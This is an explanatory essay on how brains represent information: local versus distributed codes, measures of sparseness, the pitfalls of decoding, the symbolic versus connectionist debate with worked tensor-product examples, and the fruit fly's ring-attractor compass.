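# Symbols, analogues and distributed codes in the brain: what neural recordings show, and what follows for artificial neural networks

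## What it means for the brain to use symbols, analogues or distributed codes

Neural representation is the way brain activity stands for something, such as a face, a direction, a number or the meaning of a word. Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses, and the rate at which a neuron sends them, called its firing rate, changes with what the animal sees, does or remembers. Neuroscientists record these rates and try to work out what they represent. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for longer about what form representations take. According to one proposal, some brain circuits are inborn representations of things perceived, and these representations work as symbols.

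The proposal makes three claims, involving symbols, analogue representations and hardwired circuits. A symbol is a discrete, reusable unit that stays the same across contexts and can combine with others by rule. An analogue representation has a structure that mirrors the structure of what it represents. A hardwired circuit is one that genes and spontaneous development set up before the relevant experience.

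Something can be symbolic, analogue or innate without being either of the other two. The digits on a thermometer are symbols, but the numeral "74" is not taller or hotter than "73", and people have to learn to read them. A photograph of a street is an analogue, because neighbouring points on the paper match neighbouring points in the scene and lighter patches match brighter ones. But it has no reusable units, and it could not exist until someone photographed the street. Sneezing is innate, since newborns do it without practice, but the reflex is neither a picture of dust nor a word for it. Proving that a brain area is innate therefore gives no evidence that it contains symbols.

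The word "representation" has a loose sense and a strict one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the animal's goals, whether it is in a format the rest of the brain can use, and whether the brain uses it. In the loosest sense, heart rate represents excitement because the two go together. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them much further before a simple readout could identify the object. In the strict sense, which the claim about symbols needs, a neural state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the rest of the brain uses the state to stand for it.

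Correlation alone also cannot explain how brain activity can misrepresent something. People often see a face in an electrical outlet. If some activity correlates with both faces and outlets, it is an accurate sign of "face or outlet". The response to an outlet counts as a mistake only if the activity's function is to help find other people.

### Local, distributed and sparse codes

Neural codes differ in how many neurons they use to represent one item. In a local code, one neuron, or a few interchangeable ones, represents one item and nothing else. The standard example is the "grandmother cell", which is active only when a person sees their grandmother. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares this to a keyboard on which each key types one character. In a distributed code, an item is represented by a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which helps to represent many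 items. In a sparse code, only a small share of the neurons is active for any one item.

A group of 100 neurons, each either on or off, can represent 100 items if each item has its own neuron. If each item is a pattern with exactly five neurons on, the group can represent (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 75,287,520 items. If any pattern is allowed, it can represent 2^100 items, about 1.3 × 10^30.

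| Code for 100 on/off neurons | Items | Active neurons that two random items share, on average | Effect of one dead neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per item | 100 | 0 | One item disappears |
| Exactly five active | 75,287,520 | 0.25 | 5% of items lose one of their five active neurons |
| Any pattern | 2^100 | 25 | Every item loses one of its 100 on/off values |

Shared neurons cause interference between items. Two dense patterns active at once may look like a third, whereas two locally coded items activate separate neurons and are not confused. Sharing also interferes with learning, because changing the connections of neurons active for one item alters the effect of every other item that uses them. Foldiak and Endres point out that, for this reason, simple learning rules can store only a limited number of dense patterns, whereas a local code can link an item to a response in a single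 trial.

This overlap also allows generalisation. As Rolls explains in *Cortical coding* (2017), a receiving neuron in effect multiplies each incoming firing rate by the strength of the connection and adds up the products. An input that resembles a familiar one yields a similar sum, so an animal can apply what it has learned about one dog to another. A strictly local code does not generalise in this way, because each neuron signals only whether its own item is present. Overlap helps only if similar things have similar patterns. If patterns were assigned at random, their overlap would still cause interference but would not support useful generalisation.

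The capacities in the table are maximums, and a brain that reached them would be fragile. If all 2^100 patterns stood for something, the death of one neuron would make every item indistinguishable from one other item. Distributed codes survive damage well when the brain uses a small fraction of the possible patterns, so that a damaged pattern is still closer to its original than to any other pattern in use. A local code can protect against damage by using duplicate neurons, but with five neurons per item, the 100 neurons represent only 20 items.

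A neuron is selective if it responds to few things, and invariant if it responds in much the same way to one thing in different forms. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and such neurons are to be expected in a distributed code.

### Measuring sparseness

Real neurons fire at graded rates, so researchers need a measure that does not depend on a cut-off between "on" and "off". A common one is

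a = (mean rate)² / mean of (rate²).

Suppose one of ten neurons fires at 10 pulses per second and the rest are silent. The mean rate is 1, and its square is 1. The mean of the squared rates is 100/10 = 10, so a = 1/10 = 0.1. If all ten fire at 10 pulses per second, both quantities are 100 and a = 1. Low values therefore mean a sparse response. Some papers reverse the scale, for instance by computing (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n) for n neurons, which gives 1 when only one neuron fires and 0 when all fire equally. A value of 0.9 can therefore describe a very selective response or a very broad one, depending on the paper.

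The formula can also measure either how sparse a population's response is, when applied across neurons for one stimulus, or how selective a neuron is, when applied across stimuli for that neuron. The two results can differ. If ten neurons are shown ten pictures and all fire only for the same one, each neuron scores 0.1, but the population's response to that picture scores 1.

A cell's number also depends on how researchers calculate it and which pictures they show. Rolls describes 14 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual pathway, that he and a colleague tested with 68 pictures. A neuron that fired for a single picture would have scored 1/68, about 0.015. The average was 0.65, and it fell to 0.33 after the researchers subtracted each neuron's firing rate with no stimulus present. Both averages exclude the neurons in the area that responded to none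 of the pictures, which were at least ten times as numerous. A low score alone cannot establish a local code, because a cell that responds to one picture in 68 might respond to hundreds of untested pictures.

### How researchers obtain the evidence

The most direct evidence comes from electrodes, fine wires that pick up the pulses of individual neurons. Most of this work uses animals, and recording in people depends on medical need. Surgeons place electrodes in the brains of some patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and the patients may agree to look at pictures or listen to speech while the electrodes are in place. Recordings from these patients led to the discovery of concept cells, neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that fire in response to any picture of a particular person, place or thing, and to its name.

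Electrodes show which cell fired and when, but they reach a tiny share of the cells in any region, and in patients the surgeon chooses the region. That choice affects comparisons between species, because firing rates differ between regions. Rolls notes that neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, commonly reach 100 pulses per second, while those in its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, typically peak at 10 to 15. A researcher who compares a human hippocampal cell with a monkey's visual cell may therefore mistake a difference between regions for a difference between species.

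Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres along each side (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017, *Decoding the Brain*), so it pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. fMRI alone cannot show whether those neurons use a local or a distributed code.

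Researchers analyse both kinds of data with decoders. They treat population activity, the firing rates of many neurons at one time, as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron (or per voxel). A linear decoder multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of a cat and a dog, where a total on one side of the threshold is decoded as "cat" and a total on the other side as "dog". Researchers fit the weights to part of the data and test them on the rest.

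Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information, but that information is sometimes of little interest. A decoder trained and tested on the same two photographs should work even on signals from the retina, where any two images produce different patterns. To show that a region distinguishes cats from dogs as categories, the decoder has to succeed with cats and dogs that were not in its training data.

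Even then, the brain may not use what the decoder found. The decoder's weights come from the researcher's analysis, and the brain may contain no cells with matching connections. Ritchie and colleagues give an example from the study of visual motion. Fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, are sensitive to motion, whereas most neurons in the area V5/MT+ encode its direction. Yet decoders applied to fMRI data do better in V1; one experiment found 86% accuracy there and 65% in V5/MT+. Decoders can also miss information that is present. In macaques, fMRI decoders could not recover the identity of a face from areas where single-neuron recordings show that it is strongly represented.

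A worse difficulty for a dispute about symbols and analogues is that a decoder can succeed using features from the wrong format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder succeeded using the decimal features of numbers, although the simulated representation was binary. Any systematic mapping between two formats can produce this result, so a decoder built on symbolic features might do well on activity that is not symbolic.

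The case that the brain uses information is stronger when that information is linked to behaviour. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged the category of shapes while fMRI recorded their brain activity. Early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, both held information about the category, but only the information in the lateral occipital cortex depended on whether the person answered correctly. Even so, a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use there but that correlates with information it uses elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the most convincing step, which is to remove or change the information and see whether later processing or behaviour changes as predicted.

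### Tests for symbols, analogues and hardwiring

In *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026), a study of monkeys that draw, Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues say that a neural population must have three properties to represent symbols. Written letters illustrate all three.

- **Invariance:** the activity does not depend on irrelevant details. An "a" is an "a" at any size.
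- **Categorical structure:** each symbol has one distinct pattern, and activity tends towards these patterns even when the input varies smoothly. A reader who meets a shape halfway between "c" and "o" takes it for one letter or the other.
- **Recombination:** the pattern for a symbol recurs wherever the symbol joins others, as the same "c" occurs in "cat" and "ace".

No single property is enough to make a code symbolic, since a light switch has two distinct categories but combines with nothing. Recombination matters most for theories of thought because it makes compositionality possible. In a compositional system, a complex representation is built from reusable parts and gets its meaning from those parts and their arrangement. Compositionality would explain systematicity, which means that anyone who can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary". It also creates the binding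 problem, which is how to link each item to its role. A neural population's patterns for Mary and John could pass all three tests without representing who loves whom.

A representation is an analogue if its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* gives the liquid thermometer as the simplest case, since the column rises with the temperature. Maley counts a neuron whose firing rate rises with the angle of the elbow as an analogue in the same sense. Maps and photographs mirror structure in several dimensions. In the brain, the test is whether relations among neural states, such as order or nearness, match relations among the things represented. An analogue need not vary smoothly, and a clock whose hand jumps from second to second is still an analogue clock. A discrete representation is therefore not necessarily a symbol, and one representation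 can be both symbol and analogue. The Roman numerals I, II and III are both, because they are discrete marks that people reuse and combine, and the number of strokes mirrors the number meant.

To test whether a circuit is hardwired, researchers check whether it exists before the relevant experience, by looking in newborns or in animals raised without that input. Recordings from experienced adults can't show whether a circuit was inborn or learned. Absence at birth is weaker evidence against hardwiring than presence is for it, because some inborn features, such as adult teeth, develop later. A circuit can also be inborn while its content is learned. For example, a brain might start life with a ready-made map and learn only later which place each point on it represents.

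### Why "symbolic" and "distributed" are compatible

*Representation in the Brain* (Roy, Perlovsky and colleagues, 2018) sorts a collection of papers under headings for single-cell, sparse distributed and symbolic accounts, but these headings answer two different questions. "Distributed" describes how neurons jointly represent an item, while "symbolic" describes whether the item keeps its identity and combines with others by rule. A representation can therefore be both. For example, a computer commonly stores the letter "A", which is a symbol, as the pattern 01000001 across eight switches, all of which are also used for other letters.

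Fodor and Pylyshyn made this distinction in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) while criticizing connectionism, the view that networks of simple units carry out cognition, with knowledge stored in the strengths of their connections. They argued that a pattern spread over many neurons has physical parts, but those parts need not have meanings of their own, and the whole pattern may be a single, indivisible symbol. A local code can also lack meaningful parts. If one neuron fired only for the thought that John loves Mary, it would be a perfect local code, but no part of it would stand for John.

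Local and distributed codes can also occur in the same circuit. In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) observe that in both schemes a neuron responds to particular patterns of input, and argue that one population should be able to produce either code depending on the task. The input to a highly selective cell may well be a distributed pattern, so finding such a cell is not evidence against distributed coding in the areas that feed it.

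Dependence on context would count against symbols. If the activity for John in "John loves Mary" had nothing in common with the activity for John in "Mary loves John", the brain would have no reusable unit for John, however many neurons were involved.

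## The dispute between symbolic and connectionist theories of thought

Symbolic theories treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, roughly as a computer program manipulates data. Connectionist theories treat it as activity passing through a network of simple units. Both sides accept that the brain is a network of neurons and that it represents the world. They disagree about whether mental representations have parts that recur in other representations, and about whether thinking depends on how those parts fit together.

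### The language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the best-known symbolic theory in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that the only plausible accounts of perception, learning and decision-making described them as computation, and that a computation needs representations to work on. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, has to represent the available actions, their likely results and how desirable those results would be. Fodor called this system of representations the language of thought. It has basic symbols and rules for combining them, as a spoken language has words and a grammar. But it is not itself English or any other spoken language, because infants and animals think without one.

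Fodor and Pylyshyn later reduced the symbolic theory to two claims. The first is that mental representations are compositional, that is, the meaning of each depends on its parts and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure, so one operation can apply to every representation of a given form. They meant both claims literally, holding that the parts correspond to physical structures in the brain and that these structures cause behaviour.

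They illustrated the claims with two imaginary machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The symbolic machine has a tape and one rule, which is to write P whenever "P and Q" appears on the tape. The expression "A and B" physically contains "A", and the same rule works on "C and D" or on far longer expressions. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" with connections to nodes labelled "A" and "B", so that exciting the first node excites the other two. Both machines get this inference right, but the node for "A and B" has no part that means A. Its label is only there for the researcher, and the machine would run the same way with any other label. The connectionist machine needs another node with its own connections to handle "C and D".

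### Productivity, systematicity and inferential coherence

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that three features of human thought require structured representations. One is productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences and thoughts. People have time for only a finite number, but they easily follow a sentence about "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and there is no obvious grammatical limit to how many more clauses could be added.

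The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists of the 1980s, doubted that people have this unlimited ability. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. But it is hard to settle whether a finite performance reflects an unlimited ability, so Fodor and Pylyshyn put more weight on the argument from systematicity, which doesn't depend on people having such an ability.

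Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematicity by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. They also claimed that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should be able to learn the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no experimental evidence for the claim about animals and said only that they were prepared to bet on it.

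Inferential coherence is systematicity applied to reasoning. Someone who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store", and also from a sentence naming four people, will infer it from one naming three. A symbolic theory predicts this because the same operation handles every case. A network with a separate node for each premise could handle lists of one, three or five people and fail on lists of two, four or six.

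### The systematicity argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and thought in general follows this pattern.
2. The pattern is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents what the thought is about.
4. If the representations of the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and the parts keep their meanings, then a mind able to form one can form the other.
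5. If the representations have no meaningful parts, a mind could have either ability without the other.
6. Nobody has offered another explanation.
7. Mental representations therefore have meaningful parts, and there is a language of thought.

Connectionists could object that they can build networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this only restates the fact to be explained. They said a theory also has to identify a mechanism that makes natural minds turn out this way, and that the only known mechanism was a symbol system.

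*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this argument poses for connectionists. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of cognition, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as implementations. They compared the brain to the VAX, a computer of the time. Its circuits are a network of elements that switch when their input crosses a threshold, which resembles a connectionist model, but at the level of its data the VAX is an ordinary symbol processor.

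They concluded that facts about neurons reveal very little about the form of thought. This goes too far, because in their own theory the parts of a thought are physical structures that cause behaviour, so recordings could in principle find them or show that they are absent. The VAX comparison shows only that finding a network in the brain is no evidence against symbols.

Other critics rejected the assumption that networks lack structured representations. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to numerous attempts to build such representations into networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

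### The connectionist position

Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues presented their approach in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In their networks, many units work at the same time. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, weighted by connection strength, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. The network learns from examples, without anyone having to write rules into it. A procedure compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the difference.

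Their best-known example was a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained on the sounds of English verbs paired with the sounds of their past tenses. The weights came to reflect which sounds go together, and the network could then produce a past tense for a verb it had not been trained on. One set of weights handled both regular verbs such as "walk" and irregular ones such as "go", without a stored rule for adding "-ed" or a separate list of exceptions. The linguists Alan Prince and Steven Pinker objected that the network's behaviour matched neither how children learn the past tense nor what adults know about it.

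Fodor and Pylyshyn sided with the linguists, but they also pointed out that whether a system stores rules does not distinguish the two theories. A symbolic machine can have its whole program wired in, with no rule written down anywhere, but it must explicitly contain the structured expressions it operates on.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a more precise account of how connectionism relates to symbols in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He proposed that the activities of individual units are "subsymbols", which represent finer features than words such as "coffee" or "cup" do. A concept that symbolic theories represent with one symbol corresponds to many subsymbols. The real processing is numerical. Many units settle on a state that satisfies as many "soft" constraints as possible, each of which other constraints can outweigh. At a coarser level of description,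 the result can look like a rule applied to symbols. Smolensky compared this to physics, where classical mechanics describes large objects well although quantum mechanics describes what actually happens. On this view, a grammar could be a good description of what people know about their language even if no process in the brain applies its rules, and people's behaviour should depart from those rules in ways that the numerical processing explains.

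A concept's representation may therefore change with its context. Smolensky suggested finding the representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for "can without coffee" from the pattern for "can with coffee". Doing the same with "man with coffee" and "man without coffee" would give a different result. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. It isn't enough for the meanings to be similar or for each relation to be transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but combining it with "slower than" supports no conclusion about speed. The reply is convincing about this kind of reasoning, but it does not show that every concept stays fixed in every context. The pattern for coffee might vary in its details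 while part of it stays the same and supports inference.

Smolensky acknowledged that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thought. The most serious difficulty was the binding problem.

### Tensor products: a network code for who loves whom

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a solution. It divides a structure into roles, such as agent (the one who loves) and patient (the one who is loved), and fillers, such as Mary and John. Each role and each filler is a pattern of activity, written as a list of numbers. Take

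Mary = (1, 2), John = (3, 1), agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1).

The simplest way to represent two people at once is to add their patterns, but the sum shows only who is involved, not who loves whom. Mary + John = (1 + 3, 2 + 1) = (4, 3), and John + Mary is also (4, 3).

Smolensky's method multiplies before it adds. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written with the sign ⊗, is a grid containing every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. With the rows separated by a semicolon:

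Mary ⊗ agent = [1×1, 1×0; 2×1, 2×0] = [1, 0; 2, 0]

John ⊗ patient = [3×0, 3×1; 1×0, 1×1] = [0, 3; 0, 1]

Adding these grids number by number gives "Mary loves John". The same steps with the roles swapped give "John loves Mary". The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences, but a third role could hold it.

| Sentence | Fillers added | Filler–role products added |
|---|---|---|
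| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | [1, 3; 2, 1] |
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | [3, 1; 1, 2] |

To find the agent of "Mary loves John", a network multiplies each row by the agent pattern (1, 0) and adds. The top row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), the pattern for Mary. Using the patient pattern (0, 1) instead gives (3, 1), the pattern for John.

With these roles the method is not very different from a filing cabinet, because the left column simply holds a copy of the agent and the right column a copy of the patient. Smolensky calls such codes semi-local, and notes that many earlier networks used them. The method becomes more interesting when the roles are distributed too. Let agent = (2, 1) and patient = (1, 1). "Mary loves John" is now

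[2, 1; 4, 2] + [3, 3; 1, 1] = [5, 4; 5, 3].

Every number in this grid depends on both Mary and John, but a network can still recover them. To recover the agent, it needs multipliers that give 1 when applied to the agent role and 0 when applied to the patient role. These are (1, −1), since 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Applied to the grid, they give 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, which is Mary. The multipliers for the patient, (−1, 2), give (3, 1), which is John.

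Smolensky proved that the fillers can always be recovered exactly if each role has one filler and no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. A network that takes a shortcut by using the role pattern (2, 1) itself as the multipliers gets (14, 13), which is five times the pattern for Mary, the correct filler, plus three times the pattern for John. The shortcut avoids this mixing only when the role patterns are at right angles to one another.

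With this method, a network that adds together the grids for "Mary loves John" and "Sue loves Bill" gets the same total as for "Mary loves Bill" and "Sue loves John", so it cannot tell the two pairs apart. Roles that depend on neighbours avoid this confusion. The past-tense network used such roles, representing "weed" as a "w" at the start before "ee", an "ee" between "w" and "d", and a "d" at the end after "ee". But these roles give a string of three identical sounds the same code as a string of four. Tensor products also grow quickly. Binding fillers of 100 units to roles of 10 units takes 1,000 units, and each further level of nesting, as in "Bill thinks that Mary loves John", multiplies the number by 10. Later methods compress the products to keep the size fixed, but they recover the fillers less exactly.

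### Whether the parts are really there

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991; first published in 1990) argued that tensor products do not meet the challenge. Writing the sentence "Mary loves John" requires writing "Mary". In a symbol system, a part is present whenever the whole is present, so it can affect what happens next. The grid [5, 4; 5, 3] contains no copy of Mary's pattern, (1, 2). A mathematician can calculate that the pattern went into the grid, but the same grid also results from binding (5, 5) to the role (1, 0) and (4, 3) to the role (0, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts of a tensor product are not present when the network runs, so they cannot cause anything.

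They also argued that a theory should explain why minds have to be systematic, since systematicity appears to be a law of psychology. Showing that a network can be systematic does not meet this standard.

Smolensky answered at length in 1995. *CONNECTIONISM AND THE PROBLEM OF SYSTEMATICITY (CONTINUED)* (Fodor, 1997) describes his answer as the claim that mental representations are patterns of activity that encode the tree-like structures of symbolic theory. Smolensky accepted that only the activity and the connections have causal effects, but held that the encoded structure is still needed to explain why the network computes what it does.

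In the example above, suppose a network has to turn "Mary loves John" into "John loves Mary". It can replace each row (x, y) of the grid with (3y − x, y), so the top row (5, 4) becomes (7, 4) and the bottom row (5, 3) becomes (4, 3). The result, [7, 4; 4, 3], is the code for "John loves Mary" with these roles. The network never extracted Mary or John, yet the same fixed weights exchange the roles of any two people. An explanation of why these weights work has to mention agents and patients.

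This weakens the claim that only separately present parts can support structure-sensitive processing. It does less to meet the demand for necessity, because the exchange works for everyone only if the network applies the same weights to both rows. A network with different weights for each row would be equally connectionist but would scramble the sentence. Fodor argued in 1997 that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

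The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003) that symbolic theories have a similar difficulty. A symbol system could have a grammar in which every sentence is "John loves" followed by an object, and the only object is "Mary". It would have parts, rules and compositional meanings, but could not express that Mary loves John. To guarantee systematicity, a symbolic theory has to add that the mind's rules treat John and Mary as the same type of thing. So both theories can accommodate systematicity, but neither explains it without a further assumption about how minds develop.

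By then other connectionists had built networks that seemed to behave systematically. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. The disagreement continued into 2025, when Woydt, Wüst and colleagues argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, from the errors of a more recent network, that training had still not produced human-like compositionality.

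### Variables, memory and the later case for symbols

The psychologist Gary Marcus moved the argument from sentences to variables in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A variable is a placeholder, like x in "the output is the same as x", and a rule with a variable applies to any value. Marcus described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones such as 1010, which end in 0. When given 1111, people who have seen these examples usually answer 1111, but the network produced 1110. Every training example had required its last output unit to be off, so that unit's weights had adjusted to keep it off, and nothing the other units learned about copying could transfer to it.

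Marcus and colleagues had also found in 1999 that seven-month-old infants can generalise such patterns. The infants listened for two minutes to sequences like "ga ti ga", then heard sequences of new syllables. They paid more attention to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to those that followed it, such as "wo fe wo". Connectionists responded with networks that also picked up the pattern, some of which had first been trained to tell whether two syllables were the same. Marcus objected that some of these models had a rule about sameness built into their training. The copying example is a strong objection to networks in which each unit learns separately, but a weaker one to networks that apply the same weights in every position, since what they learn in one position holds in the others. Marcus did not deny that such networks are possible, but argued that they succeed by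 implementing operations on variables.

Gallistel and King's *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) starts from what animals have to remember. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. To do this, it must add each step to a stored total of how far it has gone in each direction. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago, and stop looking for worms that will have rotted. Gallistel and King argued that such behaviour requires a memory like a computer's, in which a mechanism can write a value to a location, keep it indefinitely, and use the location's address to fetch it for a calculation that nobody could have foreseen.

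Their main reason is the number of possible combinations. Among 1,000 remembered values there are 499,500 pairs, and a brain cannot have a ready-made circuit to compare each pair. Having one comparison circuit and a way of bringing any two values to it needs far less circuitry. An address also serves as a variable, since it stays the same while the value stored there changes. Gallistel and King doubted that changes in the connections between neurons could provide such a memory. Many different histories can leave a connection equally strong, so the brain cannot recover the values that produced that strength. They suggested that neurons might instead store values in molecules inside the cell.

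The argument shows that some animals need more than a list of associations, but it gives less reason to think that networks of neurons can't meet that need. Neurons that excite one another can hold a value in their continuing activity and update it as signals arrive, which is one way to keep the ant's running total. The jay's memories are harder to explain this way because they are numerous and last for days. Even if the brain needs stored values that other circuits can fetch, that doesn't establish whether it stores them in molecules, in connections or in both.

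Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum brought together more recent evidence in *The best game in town* (2023). They described a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together:

- discrete parts;
- roles that are independent of their fillers;
- a structure of predicates and arguments, as in "loves (Mary, John)";
- logical operators such as "not" and "or";
- availability for many kinds of inference;
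- abstract content.

They found signs of these properties in adult vision, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in quick, automatic judgements. For example, people can visually track an object while its colour or shape changes, which suggests that the brain represents the object separately from its features.

The journal published many replies. Roskies and Allen argued that a language of thought may be a useful, simplified model of processes that do not fully meet its requirements, which is close to Smolensky's position in 1988. McGrath, Russin and colleagues asked whether the six properties are signs of a language of thought or what a language of thought consists of. If they are signs, researchers still have to find the mechanism that makes them occur together. But if a language of thought consists of these properties, any artificial network with all six has one, whatever happens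 inside it. Behaviour alone cannot decide between Smolensky's view and Fodor's, because both predict largely systematic behaviour, but evidence from inside the system, such as neural recordings, could help.

### Symbols and innateness

Fodor believed both that thought is symbolic and that much of it is innate, but the first claim does not depend on the second. In 1975 he argued that people learn a new word by forming and testing hypotheses about what it means. On this view, to learn that "bachelor" applies to unmarried men, a person must already be able to represent being unmarried and being a man. Fodor concluded that the basic symbols of thought cannot be learned. This conclusion assumes that all concept learning is hypothesis testing, and someone who rejects that assumption can still accept that thoughts have parts and structure.

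Fodor and Pylyshyn state that symbolic and connectionist theories are both neutral about innateness. They were replying to Rumelhart and McClelland, who thought it implausible that newborns have elaborate symbol systems but had no objection to innate knowledge in the form of connections present from the start.

Elman, Bates and colleagues developed the connectionist side of this question in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). They distinguished three things that genes might fix: representations, through the detailed pattern of connections between neurons; architecture, such as the types of neurons in a region and which regions connect to which; and timing, such as when a region matures. They argued that genes rarely specify detailed representations in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but that architecture and timing strongly constrain what the cortex learns. Two brains could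 therefore develop the same face area or number neurons because they share an architecture and similar experiences, without inheriting any representation of a face or a number.

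## The fly's compass and the rat's maps of space

To move in a straight line, a fruit fly must track its heading, the direction its body faces relative to its surroundings. A few dozen cells called compass neurons track it. Their input branches fill the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain, with each neuron's branches occupying one wedge. At any moment, the neurons in about a quarter of the ring are active and the rest are nearly silent. This patch of activity, called the "bump", moves round the ring as the fly turns, so positions on the ring correspond to directions in the world.

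### How a ring of neurons holds a direction

Theorists described circuits of this kind, called ring attractors, long before anyone found one. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. A ring attractor has one such pattern for each direction. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, list three requirements for the circuit. It must have only one bump, because an animal can face only one way at a time. The bump must last when there is nothing to see, and it must move by the right amount when the animal turns.

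A toy ring of twelve neurons, numbered like the hours on a clock, shows how simple connections can do all three. Each neuron is on or off. At each step, every active neuron adds 2 to its own input and to that of each of its two neighbours, then subtracts 1 from the input of all twelve. A neuron is on at the next step if its total input is above 0.

Suppose neurons 2, 3 and 4 are on. Neuron 3 gets 6 − 3 = 3, and neurons 2 and 4 each get 4 − 3 = 1, so all three stay on. Neurons 1 and 5 get 2 − 3 = −1 and stay off. The bump therefore lasts without any outside input. If an experimenter now shines a light that adds 4 to neurons 8, 9 and 10, the new bump eliminates the old one:

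| Step | Input to neurons 2, 3, 4 | Input to neurons 8, 9, 10 | Neurons on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 1, 3, 1 | −3, −3, −3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Light comes on | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 and 8, 9, 10 |
| Light stays on | −2, 0, −2 | 2, 4, 2 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Light goes off | −3, −3, −3 | 1, 3, 1 | 8, 9, 10 |

Turning requires a third kind of connection. Suppose that, during a clockwise turn, each active neuron adds an extra 2 to its clockwise neighbour. With neurons 2, 3 and 4 on, neuron 5 now gets 1 and switches on. Four active neurons produce more inhibition than three, so at the next step neuron 2 gets 4 − 4 = 0 and switches off. The centre of the bump has moved from 3 o'clock to 4 o'clock.

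The fly has separate sets of neurons for shifting the bump clockwise and anticlockwise. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that without these neurons the bump doesn't follow the fly's turns properly in the dark, and that stimulating them moves the bump in a predictable direction. Small errors in the shifts add up, so the fly also needs visual correction from "ring neurons", which respond to features in particular parts of the view and inhibit the compass neurons. A familiar scene leaves one part of the compass less inhibited than the rest, and the bump settles there.

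### Testing the fly's compass

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) were the first to observe the bump, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while its legs turned a ball floating on air. A screen around the fly rotated in response to its turns, and a fluorescent protein made active neurons glow.

When the screen showed a single vertical stripe, the bump followed the stripe. A scene with many features also produced only one bump, of almost the same width (85 degrees, against 82 for the stripe). This suggests that the neurons were not just detecting stripes or other visual features, because a map of those features would have produced a wider and more complicated pattern. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced only one bump. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though with growing error,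 and when the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

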